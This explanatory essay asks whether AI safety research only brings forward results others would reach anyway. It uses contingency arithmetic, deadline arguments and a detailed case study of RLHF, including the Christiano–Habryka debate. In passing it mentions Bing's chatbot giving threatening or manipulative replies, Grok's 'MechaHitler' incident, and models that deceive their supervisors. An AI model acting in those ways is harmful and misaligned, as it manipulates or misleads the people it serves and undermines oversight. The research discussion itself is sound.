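# Whether AI safety work only speeds up results others would reach anyway

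## The difference between bringing a result forward and making it exist

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, though some definitions are broader than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) leaves out misuse and covers only work meant to stop future AI systems from doing large unintended damage. Much of that work concerns misalignment, the tendency of a system to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend or value.

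The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have safety teams, but these make up a small share of their staff. Arb Research compared five developers and found that each had less than 5 percent of its staff on safety, and the lowest share was less than 1 percent. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also do safety research.

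If an AI safety researcher hadn't produced a result, someone else might have produced it months or years later. The researcher's impact then depends on how long that delay would have been and whether it would have done any harm.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes up often in arguments over this question. Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding it for good outputs, but for many tasks nobody can write down a rule for deciding which outputs are good. RLHF gets the rule from people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices.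 Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The main early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used Atari games and simulated robots rather than chatbots. Human raters compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. The team wanted to extend machine learning to tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and to help with the worry that AI systems pursue objectives different from ours. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train the language model InstructGPT. Raters preferred its outputs to those of the earlier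 GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way, and RLHF is now one of several stages in training leading models.

### Time gained and lasting difference

The counterfactual is what would have happened if a piece of work had not been done, for example if Christiano and colleagues had never written the 2017 paper. If another team would have published the same method eight months later, the time gained is eight months. A lasting difference is a change that no later work by others would have brought about. Without the paper, the method might never have been developed, or it might have been developed only after the industry had settled on another way of training models, and been little used.

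Both quantities depend on what counts as "the result". In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered learning a reward from human feedback and then optimising it, and they named papers from 2012 and 2014 that their algorithm followed. They claimed that their contribution was making this approach work with modern deep learning on much harder tasks. So the paper did not bring the basic idea forward, but it did bring forward the demonstration at scale, by an amount nobody has observed. The claim that "RLHF would have come anyway" could therefore be true of the idea but false of the demonstration.

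MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn this kind of comparison into arithmetic. Their aim was to help people judge historical events, and present choices, by their long-run effects. Take some feature of the world, such as the use of a particular safety technique. Let V be the total value it contributes and T the length of time it lasts, given that the event in question happened. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event made to each, compared with the counterfactual. Then:

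- significance = ΔV/ΔT, the value per unit of time over the time added
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT/T, the share of the feature's lifetime that is due to the event

Multiplying the three factors cancels everything except ΔV, the change in value, so the equation is true by construction. It is useful because it replaces one hard guess with three that may be easier.

Suppose a technique stays in use for 120 months before something better replaces it. Without the work that produced it, it would have arrived six months later and stayed in use for 114 months, so ΔT is six months and the contingency is 6/120, or 0.05. If nobody else would ever have found it, ΔT would be 120 months and the contingency would be 1. If the technique does the same amount of good every month, the work adds twenty times as much good in the second case as in the first.

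Contingency is a fraction of a technique's lifetime, so a value of 0.05 does not mean that the work hardly mattered. A technique in use for only 12 months, brought forward by the same six months, has a contingency of 0.5. If the monthly benefit is equal, the two pieces of work did the same amount of good, six months' worth.

To account for uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues use the expected values of V and T. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that others would have found the technique six months later, and a 10 percent chance that they would never have found it. The expected time added is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 120 = 17.4 months, and contingency rises from 0.05 to 0.145. The 10 percent chance contributes 12 of those 17.4 months. So even someone who is fairly sure that others would soon have reached a result may find that most of the value of the work comes from the chance that nobody else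 would have.

### When a delay amounts to an absence

All of these calculations spread the benefit evenly over the months. That is reasonable for a better battery or a cheaper vaccine, where each month of use brings its own benefit. But it is a poor fit for some safety work, because the value of a safeguard may depend on whether it exists by a particular date. After that date, which we can call the deadline, a result can no longer prevent a given catastrophe because dangerous systems are already in use.

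In a hypothetical example, a developer will put a dangerous system into wide use in month 60, causing a disaster unless a certain safeguard exists by then. The safeguard does nothing else of value, and the world would survive the disaster and keep using the safeguard afterwards. If the work is done, the safeguard stays in use for 120 months in every case below.

| Arrives with the work | Arrives without it | Contingency (ΔT/T) | Does the work prevent the disaster? |
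|---|---|---|---|
| month 40 | month 46 | 0.05 | no, the safeguard was in time either way |
| month 57 | month 63 | 0.05 | yes |
| month 70 | month 76 | 0.05 | no, it was late either way |
| month 57 | never | 1 | yes |
| month 70 | never | 1 | no, it was late either way |

The first three rows have the same time gained and the same contingency, but the work achieved something in only one of them. The second and fourth rows have contingencies as far apart as possible, six months and forever, but the work prevented the same harm in both, because a result that arrives after the deadline prevents no more harm than one that never arrives. The last row is a problem for anyone who equates importance with irreplaceability, because the researcher made something nobody else would ever have made, but too late for it to help.

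Strictly, the equation still holds in the second row. Significance there is the whole value of averting the disaster divided by six months, which is twenty times the average over the safeguard's life, and the product is correct. But nobody could calculate that figure without already knowing when the deadline fell, and the point of splitting the estimate was to avoid needing the answer first. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their definitions make most intuitive sense when an event mainly adds time and doesn't change the value of the remaining time. They also sketch an alternative in which contingency is ΔV/V, the share of the value that is due to the event. This correctly gives the second row a score of 1 and the first a score of 0, but they concede that this kind of contingency is harder to estimate.

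The table also assumes that civilisation survives the disaster. If it didn't, a safeguard that came in month 63 would never be used, and even the duration-based contingency would rise to 1. For smaller disasters, the count of months doesn't show that the safeguard came too late.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case that safety work will face something like a deadline. It argues that if AI greatly speeds up technological change, the world will have to meet several large challenges faster than its institutions can normally move, with no time for slow trial and error. We would then lose the usual remedy for a late safety measure, which is to learn from the first accident and fix things before the second.

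A single deadline, after which a safeguard would be useless, is the extreme case. Nobody knows when it would fall. Different dangers would have different deadlines, and a safeguard that misses one may be in time for the next. Many techniques also do some good every month. RLHF, for example, has made models more useful, whether or not it helps prevent a later catastrophe. Most results probably fall somewhere between providing steady benefits and mattering only if they arrive before a single deadline. The value of getting one a month earlier then depends on how likely the deadline is to fall in that month.

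A safeguard also has to be in working use by the deadline, and that can happen long after the publication of the paper that made it possible. InstructGPT came five years after the backflipping robot. If a new technique took as long to go from first demonstration to deployed product, a paper published four years before the deadline would come too late.

### Moving progress forward and changing where it leads

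The philosopher Toby Ord draws a related distinction in his June 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. Suppose an effort moved all of civilisation's progress forward by one year, including science, technology, the economy and moral norms. Ord argues that humanity will end at some point, and that the value of the extra year depends on what sets the end date, even though every later generation would seem to gain because life has tended to get better.

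If something external fixes the date of humanity's end, such as the sun burning out, then advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which could be far higher. If progress itself brings the end, say through a technology that destroys its inventors soon after they discover it, then the end also comes a year earlier. Humanity passes through the same stages but loses a year of them. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. He does not say which ending is more likely. He notes that if the final years were ten times as good as present ones, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end would be enough for the advance to break even, since a tenth of a gain of ten offsets the certain loss of one.

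Ord's suggested solution is to favour some kinds of progress over others, which he calls differential progress. The aim is "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there." Safety researchers try to do this by bringing protective knowledge forward without speeding up dangerous capabilities.

For a single result, time gained therefore has to be measured against the deadline as well as the calendar. If a technique arrives six months early but also helps developers build dangerous systems six months early, it arrives no further ahead of the danger (critics of RLHF make a charge of this sort). Ord's two categories can also overlap. Where there is a deadline, getting one safeguard a few months earlier may be enough to make a lasting difference to the world, as in the second row of the table.

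This is also why researchers study the timing of safety work in its own right. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord argues that the benefits of many kinds of work on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, depend greatly on when people do the work.

### Three questions inside "it would have happened anyway"

People who say that a safety result would have happened anyway may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

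People who say a safety result would have been reached anyway may mean that another safety researcher would have found it. That can be true of each researcher's work even when the result would not exist without the field. Suppose any of ten safety researchers would have found a certain method within a month of the others, while nobody outside the field was looking for it. Without any one of them, the method would have arrived at most a month later, but without all ten it would never have appeared. Adding up their individual contributions gives at most ten months, which greatly underestimates what the group did.

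Or they may mean that someone without safety motives would have done the work, because it improved a product or made an interesting paper. This is a much stronger claim, about the whole field. RLHF shows why it is hard to settle. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and the first reason they gave for their paper was that it would let machine learning be applied more widely. A researcher with no interest in safety could have written that part of the introduction, but it is unclear whether they would have carried the project through.

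The remaining claim is that somebody else would have done the work in time. This is clearly false if nobody else would have done it at all, for any motive, but remains open if somebody would have. A company may have every commercial reason to fix a fault and still fix it only after customers have run into it. That is good enough for a chatbot that gives rude answers, but useless for a fault whose first appearance is the catastrophe. To settle the claim, we need to know when the next person would have had the safeguard working and when the first system that needed it went into use.

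## Three views of what safety research changes

Once someone has produced a safeguard, we can only guess when the next person would have done it. We also may not learn for years when the first system dangerous enough to need it will arrive. So people who argue about what safety research changes rely on general beliefs about how discoveries happen.

Those beliefs fall roughly into three views. The comes-anyway view is that others would soon reach most safety results, so safety work changes little. The timing view is that safety research mostly changes when results arrive, and that this timing matters a great deal. The lasting-difference view is that the safety work most worth doing is work nobody else would do in time. A person can hold one view about engineering and another about theory.

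### The comes-anyway view

The case has three premises:

1. Once the tools for an idea exist, several people are likely to have the idea within a short time.
2. Developers need products that do what customers want, so they have to solve many safety problems themselves.
3. The wider field of machine learning is far larger than the safety community.

If all of this is true, others would soon have reached most of what safety researchers produce.

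Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make a sweeping case for the premise about tools. They write for Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and say that barriers can only delay it. Part of their evidence is multiple discovery, where two or more people reach the same result independently. In 1886, for example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminium. Barnett and his co-authors also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

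Their argument is about technology in general, and it applies better to some safety results than to others. They say that attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They also accept that societies can hold back a technology such as nuclear power, which has good substitutes, and they say nobody has cloned humans because the benefits would come too slowly. A safeguard against a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen gives a company no quick advantage over its rivals. So even if they are right about technology in general, it doesn't follow that such a safeguard would be developed anyway. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to the essay in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total determinism and maintains that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

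A household robot illustrates the premise about products, since one that sometimes injured children while cleaning would not sell. To make a robot that sells, its maker must get it to take account of many things that nobody thought to write into its instructions, such as a baby on the floor, an antique vase or a frayed wire. That work is already a kind of safety research. Developers have a similar reason to stop chatbots from making racist remarks. Only a few companies can build commercially viable large models, so each keeps much of the benefit of fixing this fault.

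By contrast, a theoretical result about how rational agents behave, or about what goes wrong when many AI systems interact, may apply to many kinds of system, including ones that don't exist yet. Anyone can use such a result without using it up, and it is hard to charge for. Economists call such things public goods and expect markets to supply too few of them. Economic theory therefore predicts that empirical safety work on current models has a smaller counterfactual effect than theoretical work, because companies would do more of the empirical work themselves. But theoretical work that nobody else would do may also turn out to be useless.

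Companies can be slow to adopt even very profitable improvements. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that markets are efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that few researchers work at the frontier of machine learning. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and only then did developers start training models to do it. If a simple technique that made products better could go largely unused for years, a safeguard with no obvious customer could presumably go unused for longer.

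Safety staff are a small minority even at the leading developers, but the many people outside safety teams only speed up a safety result if some of them are looking for it.

Some people argue that safety work others would have done anyway can even be harmful. If a company would have fixed a fault at its own expense, an outside researcher who fixes it frees the company to spend that money on making its systems more capable. The fix may also bring a release forward. Suppose a company will release a system once it judges the risk low enough. Its standard is likely to be laxer than the public would choose, because the company bears only part of the loss if things go wrong. Research that reduces the risk just enough to meet that standard may then lead the company to release a system that the public would still consider too risky.

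How bad this is depends on how AI systems fail. If a slightly less safe system does slightly more harm, every bit of safety research helps. If systems look safe until they suddenly fail, fixing small faults makes weak systems profitable and speeds the arrival of strong ones without making the strong ones safe. In that case, extra research does the most good when the total is close to what is needed, and little when the field has barely started or has already done more than enough.

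### The timing view

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, accepts many of the factual claims behind the comes-anyway view. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that over time it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it." A critic in the comments concluded that his work must have made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that, by the same reasoning, scaling up language models made no difference to the arrival of advanced AI, since somebody would have scaled them up anyway. He wrote that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that he thinks it is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering.

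Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Somebody would eventually have reached almost every result in science and engineering.
2. Many results build on earlier ones, so getting one sooner lets the next piece of work start sooner.
3. How much harm a dangerous technology does depends on which safeguards exist when it arrives.
4. Bringing results forward is therefore the normal way for research to do good, and it can do a great deal.

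A main reason to accept the argument is that rejecting it implies nearly all of science is worthless, since somebody else would have made most discoveries within a couple of years. Yet without the people who were first to each discovery, the world would be permanently a couple of years behind in everything, and noticeably poorer.

If results build on each other, a small head start can be very valuable. Suppose a field makes one important discovery a year, in a fixed order, and each is worth $1 billion a year from then on. Somebody makes the 2025 discovery in 2024. If everyone else then moves on to the next problem, every later discovery also arrives a year early, and the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the pattern lasts. After twenty years that comes to $20 billion, from a result that others would have reached within a year. If the later discoveries didn't depend on this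 one, the total gain would be $1 billion.

The larger figure is correct only if each discovery depends on nothing but the one before it. If the next step also needs faster computers or a more capable model, researchers reach that point early but then have to wait, and the head start is lost. This often happens in safety research. For instance, it is hard to study how a model deceives its supervisors before there is a model able to do it.

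If the date of a result matters for safety, it also matters for dangerous capabilities. Conjecture makes this argument against people who excuse work on capabilities by saying that others would soon have done it. If every safety researcher reasoned that way, the small accelerations would add up. Conjecture also argues that because progress is roughly exponential for a time, a small early gain can bring the first lethal system much closer.

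The arithmetic supports part of this. If capability doubles every year, a project that adds one unit when the level is 1 raises it to 2 and saves a full year. Adding one unit when the level is 8 raises it to 9 and saves about two months. The same contribution saves more time if it comes early. But the time saved doesn't grow afterwards, even though the gap between capability with the project and capability without it keeps widening.

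In the same exchange, Christiano wrote that any harm from speeding up capabilities has to be compared quantitatively with the benefits. So on the timing view, a result's harms and benefits both still count, even if others would have done the work anyway.

### The lasting-difference view

People who hold the lasting-difference view start from the same history of multiple discovery as Mechanize does, and take different advice from it. Lists of discoveries that several people made at once are useful for predicting where science is going regardless of what anyone does. Someone who wants to change where it goes should study the opposite cases, the discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Their premises are:

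1. If others would have reached a result shortly afterwards, the person who reached it first changed little.
2. Most results in busy areas of research are like that.
3. Researchers can tell, at least roughly, which problems nobody else is about to solve.
4. Anyone who wants to make a large difference should therefore work on those problems.

Someone who holds the timing view would reject the opening premise. The claim that researchers can spot such problems is also hard to check against history. We can be sure that nobody else was close to a discovery only if nobody repeated it for a long time, and that often means that nobody paid attention to it either. Gregor Mendel was far ahead of his field, but his laws of heredity went unused for decades until other scientists rediscovered them, so his work may have changed little.

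A more cautious version of the view compares how likely each kind of work is to have an effect and how large that effect would be. Mainstream work is fairly likely to have an effect, but probably a small one, because someone else would probably have had the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual work will probably have no effect, but any effect it does have may be large. This comparison was originally a warning about harm. Unusual research is less likely to speed up dangerous AI, but might speed it up by more, so researchers of both kinds should be careful about what they publish. The same reasoning applies to benefits.

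Suppose a mainstream project has an 80 percent chance of bringing a safeguard forward by three months, and an unusual project has a 2 percent chance of bringing a different one forward by ten years. Each has an expected gain of 2.4 months. Suppose also that a successful project makes its safeguard ready today, and that a disaster either safeguard could prevent is equally likely to come in any month of the next ten years. Each project then has a 2 percent chance of preventing the disaster. If the disaster must instead come within five years, the unusual project's chance is still 2 percent, because the last five of the ten years it gains would fall after the disaster. The mainstream project's chance rises to 4 percent, because its three months cover a larger share of the dangerous period. Expecting the disaster sooner is therefore a reason to care less about whether a result is irreplaceable.

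Recent advice to researchers has focused on what AI companies will do without help. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release a system without solving them. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, because it removes an obstacle to releasing very powerful AI and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

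On this account, the value of the work can change while it is going on. Dai counts making an obscure problem obvious as almost as good as solving it, but thinks the researcher should then move on to something else. A commenter on a follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, applies the idea to employers, arguing that alignment work at AI companies, meaning work to prevent misalignment, will almost by definition be on legible problems. The commenter makes exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different, or who are helping colleagues see problems they have missed.

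All this assumes that leaders will hold back a system with known faults. A commenter under Dai's post doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok. If leaders release systems regardless, solving a visible problem doesn't bring the release forward, and Dai's reason for avoiding such work no longer applies. But the view that the results would come anyway is also weaker, because companies that can sell a faulty system don't have to fix it. Work on well-known problems would then be harder to replace than either side supposes.

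Dai also considers a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that solving an obscure problem may require solving a more visible one first. Dai disputes how strong that dependence is, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Another piece of advice, which falls between the timing and lasting-difference views, is to look for problems that AI companies don't see now but will probably see by the time they release systems powerful enough to transform society. The companies will then want a solution, and a researcher who started early may have one ready. The early start gains little if a company would notice the problem three years before release and could solve it in one year, but it might determine whether a solution exists in time if the company would notice only six months before.

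### The same facts, different conclusions

Barnett and colleagues and Conjecture disagree about whether an earlier date is good. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is inevitable, but they still think the date matters and want to hasten it, because they expect automation to bring medical cures and longer lives to billions of people alive today. Conjecture also thinks the date matters, but wants it to be later, because it fears that lethal systems will arrive before anyone has solved alignment. The two could agree on how many months a piece of work would save and still disagree about whether saving them was good.

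Better evidence about how much sooner a safeguard was developed may not settle whether the work was worth doing. Three researchers might agree that, if one of them hadn't developed a method for catching deceptive models, another team would have done so nine months later. One says the work made almost no difference, because dangerous systems are at least ten years away. Another says it was well worth doing, because two further safeguards depend on it and dangerous systems may arrive in three years. The third agrees about the three years but thinks the time would have been better spent on a problem nobody else was working on.

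To settle it, they would have to answer other questions:

- Did early safety work on RLHF help to solve harder problems, and how much did it speed up dangerous capabilities?
- How often do several people make the same discovery, and how far apart are they?
- When a field loses a leading scientist, do others do the missing work?
- Which safety problems do companies have to solve before they can sell a system, and do they solve them in time?
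- How much do machine learning researchers with no interest in safety contribute to it anyway?
- How much does getting a safeguard a month earlier reduce the risk of catastrophe?
- Does some safety research need so many steps in sequence that extra people can't make up for a late start?
- Will AI systems soon do the research that people could do now?
- Is someone who first frames a problem harder to replace than someone who solves it?
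- Do early techniques and standards last, or do later ones replace them whatever came first?

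## The dispute over RLHF

Of all safety results, RLHF has prompted the most detailed argument about what would have happened without it. Christiano published his defence of the method in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed it in the comments, and the two exchanged estimates of how many weeks ChatGPT had hastened powerful AI by.

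### From a proposal to a product

Christiano first posted on the subject in 2015. In *Efficient feedback*, an early post on the website Arbital, he imagined training a system to answer questions. People could write answers for it to copy, but then it would get no credit for a good answer that nobody had written down. They could instead rate the system's own answers, but those would change as it learned, so people would have to keep rating new ones. Christiano suggested what was, in effect, the reward model. He thought the idea was straightforward but expected it to be hard to get working.

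Christiano says most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. The 2017 paper weakened that objection. Christiano and his colleagues needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task, and people judged less than 1 percent of what the system did.

Applying RLHF to language models took longer. Christiano had hoped to finish a version in the first half of 2018, but an early prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving published the first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which used a version of GPT-2. After 5,000 human comparisons, raters preferred the model's story continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Its summaries were less impressive, since even with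 60,000 comparisons it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text.

In a follow-up paper, researchers improved the summaries enough that the method seemed ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and his former colleagues published InstructGPT in March 2022. ChatGPT came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

### Would another lab have done it?

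Christiano accepted that others would have developed RLHF eventually, but he wanted to do it early so that work on more ambitious methods could begin. Several of those proposals also train a model on scarce human judgments, so somebody had to get the simple version working first. He also thought it was good to push people towards a cleaner method. Developers can change what RLHF rewards by altering the reward model, while some cruder methods offer no comparable control.

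Habryka doubted that RLHF was inevitable on any short timescale. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 what a large language model could do, but he wrote that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind would have been a poor test of whether other labs would develop RLHF independently, since its researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper and Irving later moved there.

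Christiano replied that RLHF hadn't yet mattered much commercially, and that companies would have adopted it once it did. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3, so Christiano thought Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and he wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano.

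Schulman later confirmed part of this account. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that GPT-2 hadn't fully convinced him and that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3. But he worked at the company that had already developed RLHF for language models, so his career can't show what an outsider would have done.

The best evidence about outsiders comes from research on news summaries. In the same month that Ziegler and colleagues published their method, a team from Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University published a very similar one in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), without giving a safety motive. Researchers had been training summarisers to score well on ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Böhm and colleagues found that more than half of the summaries that scored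 well on ROUGE were not good according to human raters. So they trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 summaries, then used reinforcement learning to train summarisers to score well on it.

Their best reward model even used the same formula as the 2017 paper. If the model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

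For example, scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73 percent chance that the person picks A. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, so it had been available to anyone for decades.

This is good evidence that people without safety motives were close to the idea by 2019. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without Christiano, because it came two years after his paper. A better news summariser is also far from a general assistant.

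Later research has found other ways to get much the same result. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes several that need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (2023) adjusts the language model directly from people's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (2024) needs only a label for whether each output is desirable.

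Developers can also replace the human raters with a model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) asked a model which of two answers better fitted a given principle. Christiano wrote that he and his colleagues had discussed this possibility at the time. If RLHF had come late enough, models might already have predicted human judgments so well that nobody needed to collect new ones.

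The exact recipe was therefore probably replaceable. It is harder to tell whether the general idea was replaceable too, because the people who developed these alternatives already knew RLHF worked.

### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Habryka called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues, where a model learns to imitate examples, would have had a very similar effect.

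*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, gives a rough comparison of RLHF with supervised training. Raters preferred the RLHF model to a supervised model of the same size about 73 percent of the time. They also preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest RLHF model took less than 2 percent of the computing power needed for GPT-3. Such a large improvement from so little computing power had obvious commercial value, as Habryka argued, but many other companies could also have afforded to look for it.

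Schulman's view falls between the two. Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which let customers give a model extra training. Schulman said that one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, but that several rounds with people editing the model's own outputs could have come "pretty close", though it would have taken real work. He added that this process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning, so the substitute he described was already somewhat like RLHF.

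The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a recent course, credits RLHF with making models' answers more direct, conversational and better formatted, which made the models easier to use every day. Those gains helped to sell the product, but they don't show how close a well-made supervised version would have come to matching them.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Some of its replies were threatening or manipulative. Outside observers inferred that Microsoft had trained it on sample dialogues without RLHF. Habryka argued that this tested the next best method, and that the result was economically unviable. Microsoft later confirmed that the underlying model was an early version of GPT-4, so the model itself wasn't the problem. At the start of March a Microsoft manager wrote that the company's latest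 changes included models trained with RLHF.

But Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Microsoft was in a hurry, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a model that needed more training. The chatbot could search the web, so its input could include users' accounts of its own strangest replies. One commenter noted that Bing repeated itself in a way that earlier models trained without RLHF had not. Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly.

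Even a clean comparison would have shown only how useful RLHF was, not how soon another company would have developed it. The more a chatbot needs RLHF to sell, the stronger the commercial reason for someone else to invent it. Habryka recalled, though he allowed that he might be misremembering, that Christiano reasoned in the other direction before ChatGPT. Companies weren't working on RLHF, so a lack of it probably wasn't holding their products back. Both inferences assume that companies can tell in advance what will sell, but ChatGPT's popularity reportedly surprised even OpenAI.

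### Days, weeks or months

Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. They cover his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. But Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly and put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano readily accepted.

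They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up general AI. Christiano guessed that a rise of 2 to 5 percent would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Including all other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the new money would go directly towards building general AI, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important as the average dollar spent on AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

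These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF's share is smaller. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought supervised training would have done nearly as well, so his figure for RLHF must be a small part of 1 to 4 weeks. All these figures are guesses by two people who knew the field well.

They disagreed partly because they treated the counterfactual differently. Christiano argued that people would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, less than four months after ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward by a few months. He suggested asking how much investment was brought forward, and by how long.

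Christiano accepted that there was a serious case against his side, but he thought it was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, with RLHF a minor part of it.

### One counterfactual for benefits and harms

Habryka recalled that, before ChatGPT, people who worked on RLHF had told him the work might well not happen without them. If they believed that, they couldn't also excuse its harms by saying somebody else would have caused them.

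Suppose the work brings RLHF forward by g months, and each of those months does B good and H harm. The net effect is g × (B − H). If RLHF was nearly inevitable, g might be 2 instead of 24, which would make both the good and the harm a twelfth as large. The work would then matter less, but if it was harmful on balance, it would still be harmful.

The only legitimate way to treat the two differently is to argue that they have different dates. Christiano's position depends on this argument. He held that safety researchers got RLHF well before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have developed it themselves by the time it did. Suppose researchers gained 24 months and products gained only 2, with a benefit per month (B) of 1 and a harm per month (H) of 3. The net effect is then 24 − 6 = 18, a net benefit. If products had also gained 24 months, it would have been 24 − 72 = −48, a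 net harm. Whether the work did good or harm therefore depends on how many months products gained, so it matters a great deal whether rival labs were close to developing RLHF.

The benefit also has to be real, and InstructGPT's own safety gains were modest. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. So most of the benefit Christiano claimed had to come from the research that RLHF made possible.

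### Why the head start did not carry over

Christiano had in mind two kinds of research meant for questions too hard for a person to judge alone. In debate, AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In task decomposition, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. Both use the same basic techniques as RLHF. Christiano had hoped to have a prototype of task decomposition by about the end of 2018.

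Christiano wrote that the most compelling argument against the impact of early RLHF was that the models weren't good enough. He had expected these methods to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but said he was off by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited small models better.

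Work that needs a larger model can't start until that model exists, however early RLHF arrives. Suppose serious work on debate needs both RLHF and large enough models, which arrive in 2023. If RLHF arrives in 2019 instead of 2021, that work still begins in 2023. If RLHF arrives in 2019 instead of 2024, the work begins only one year earlier, in 2023 instead of 2024.

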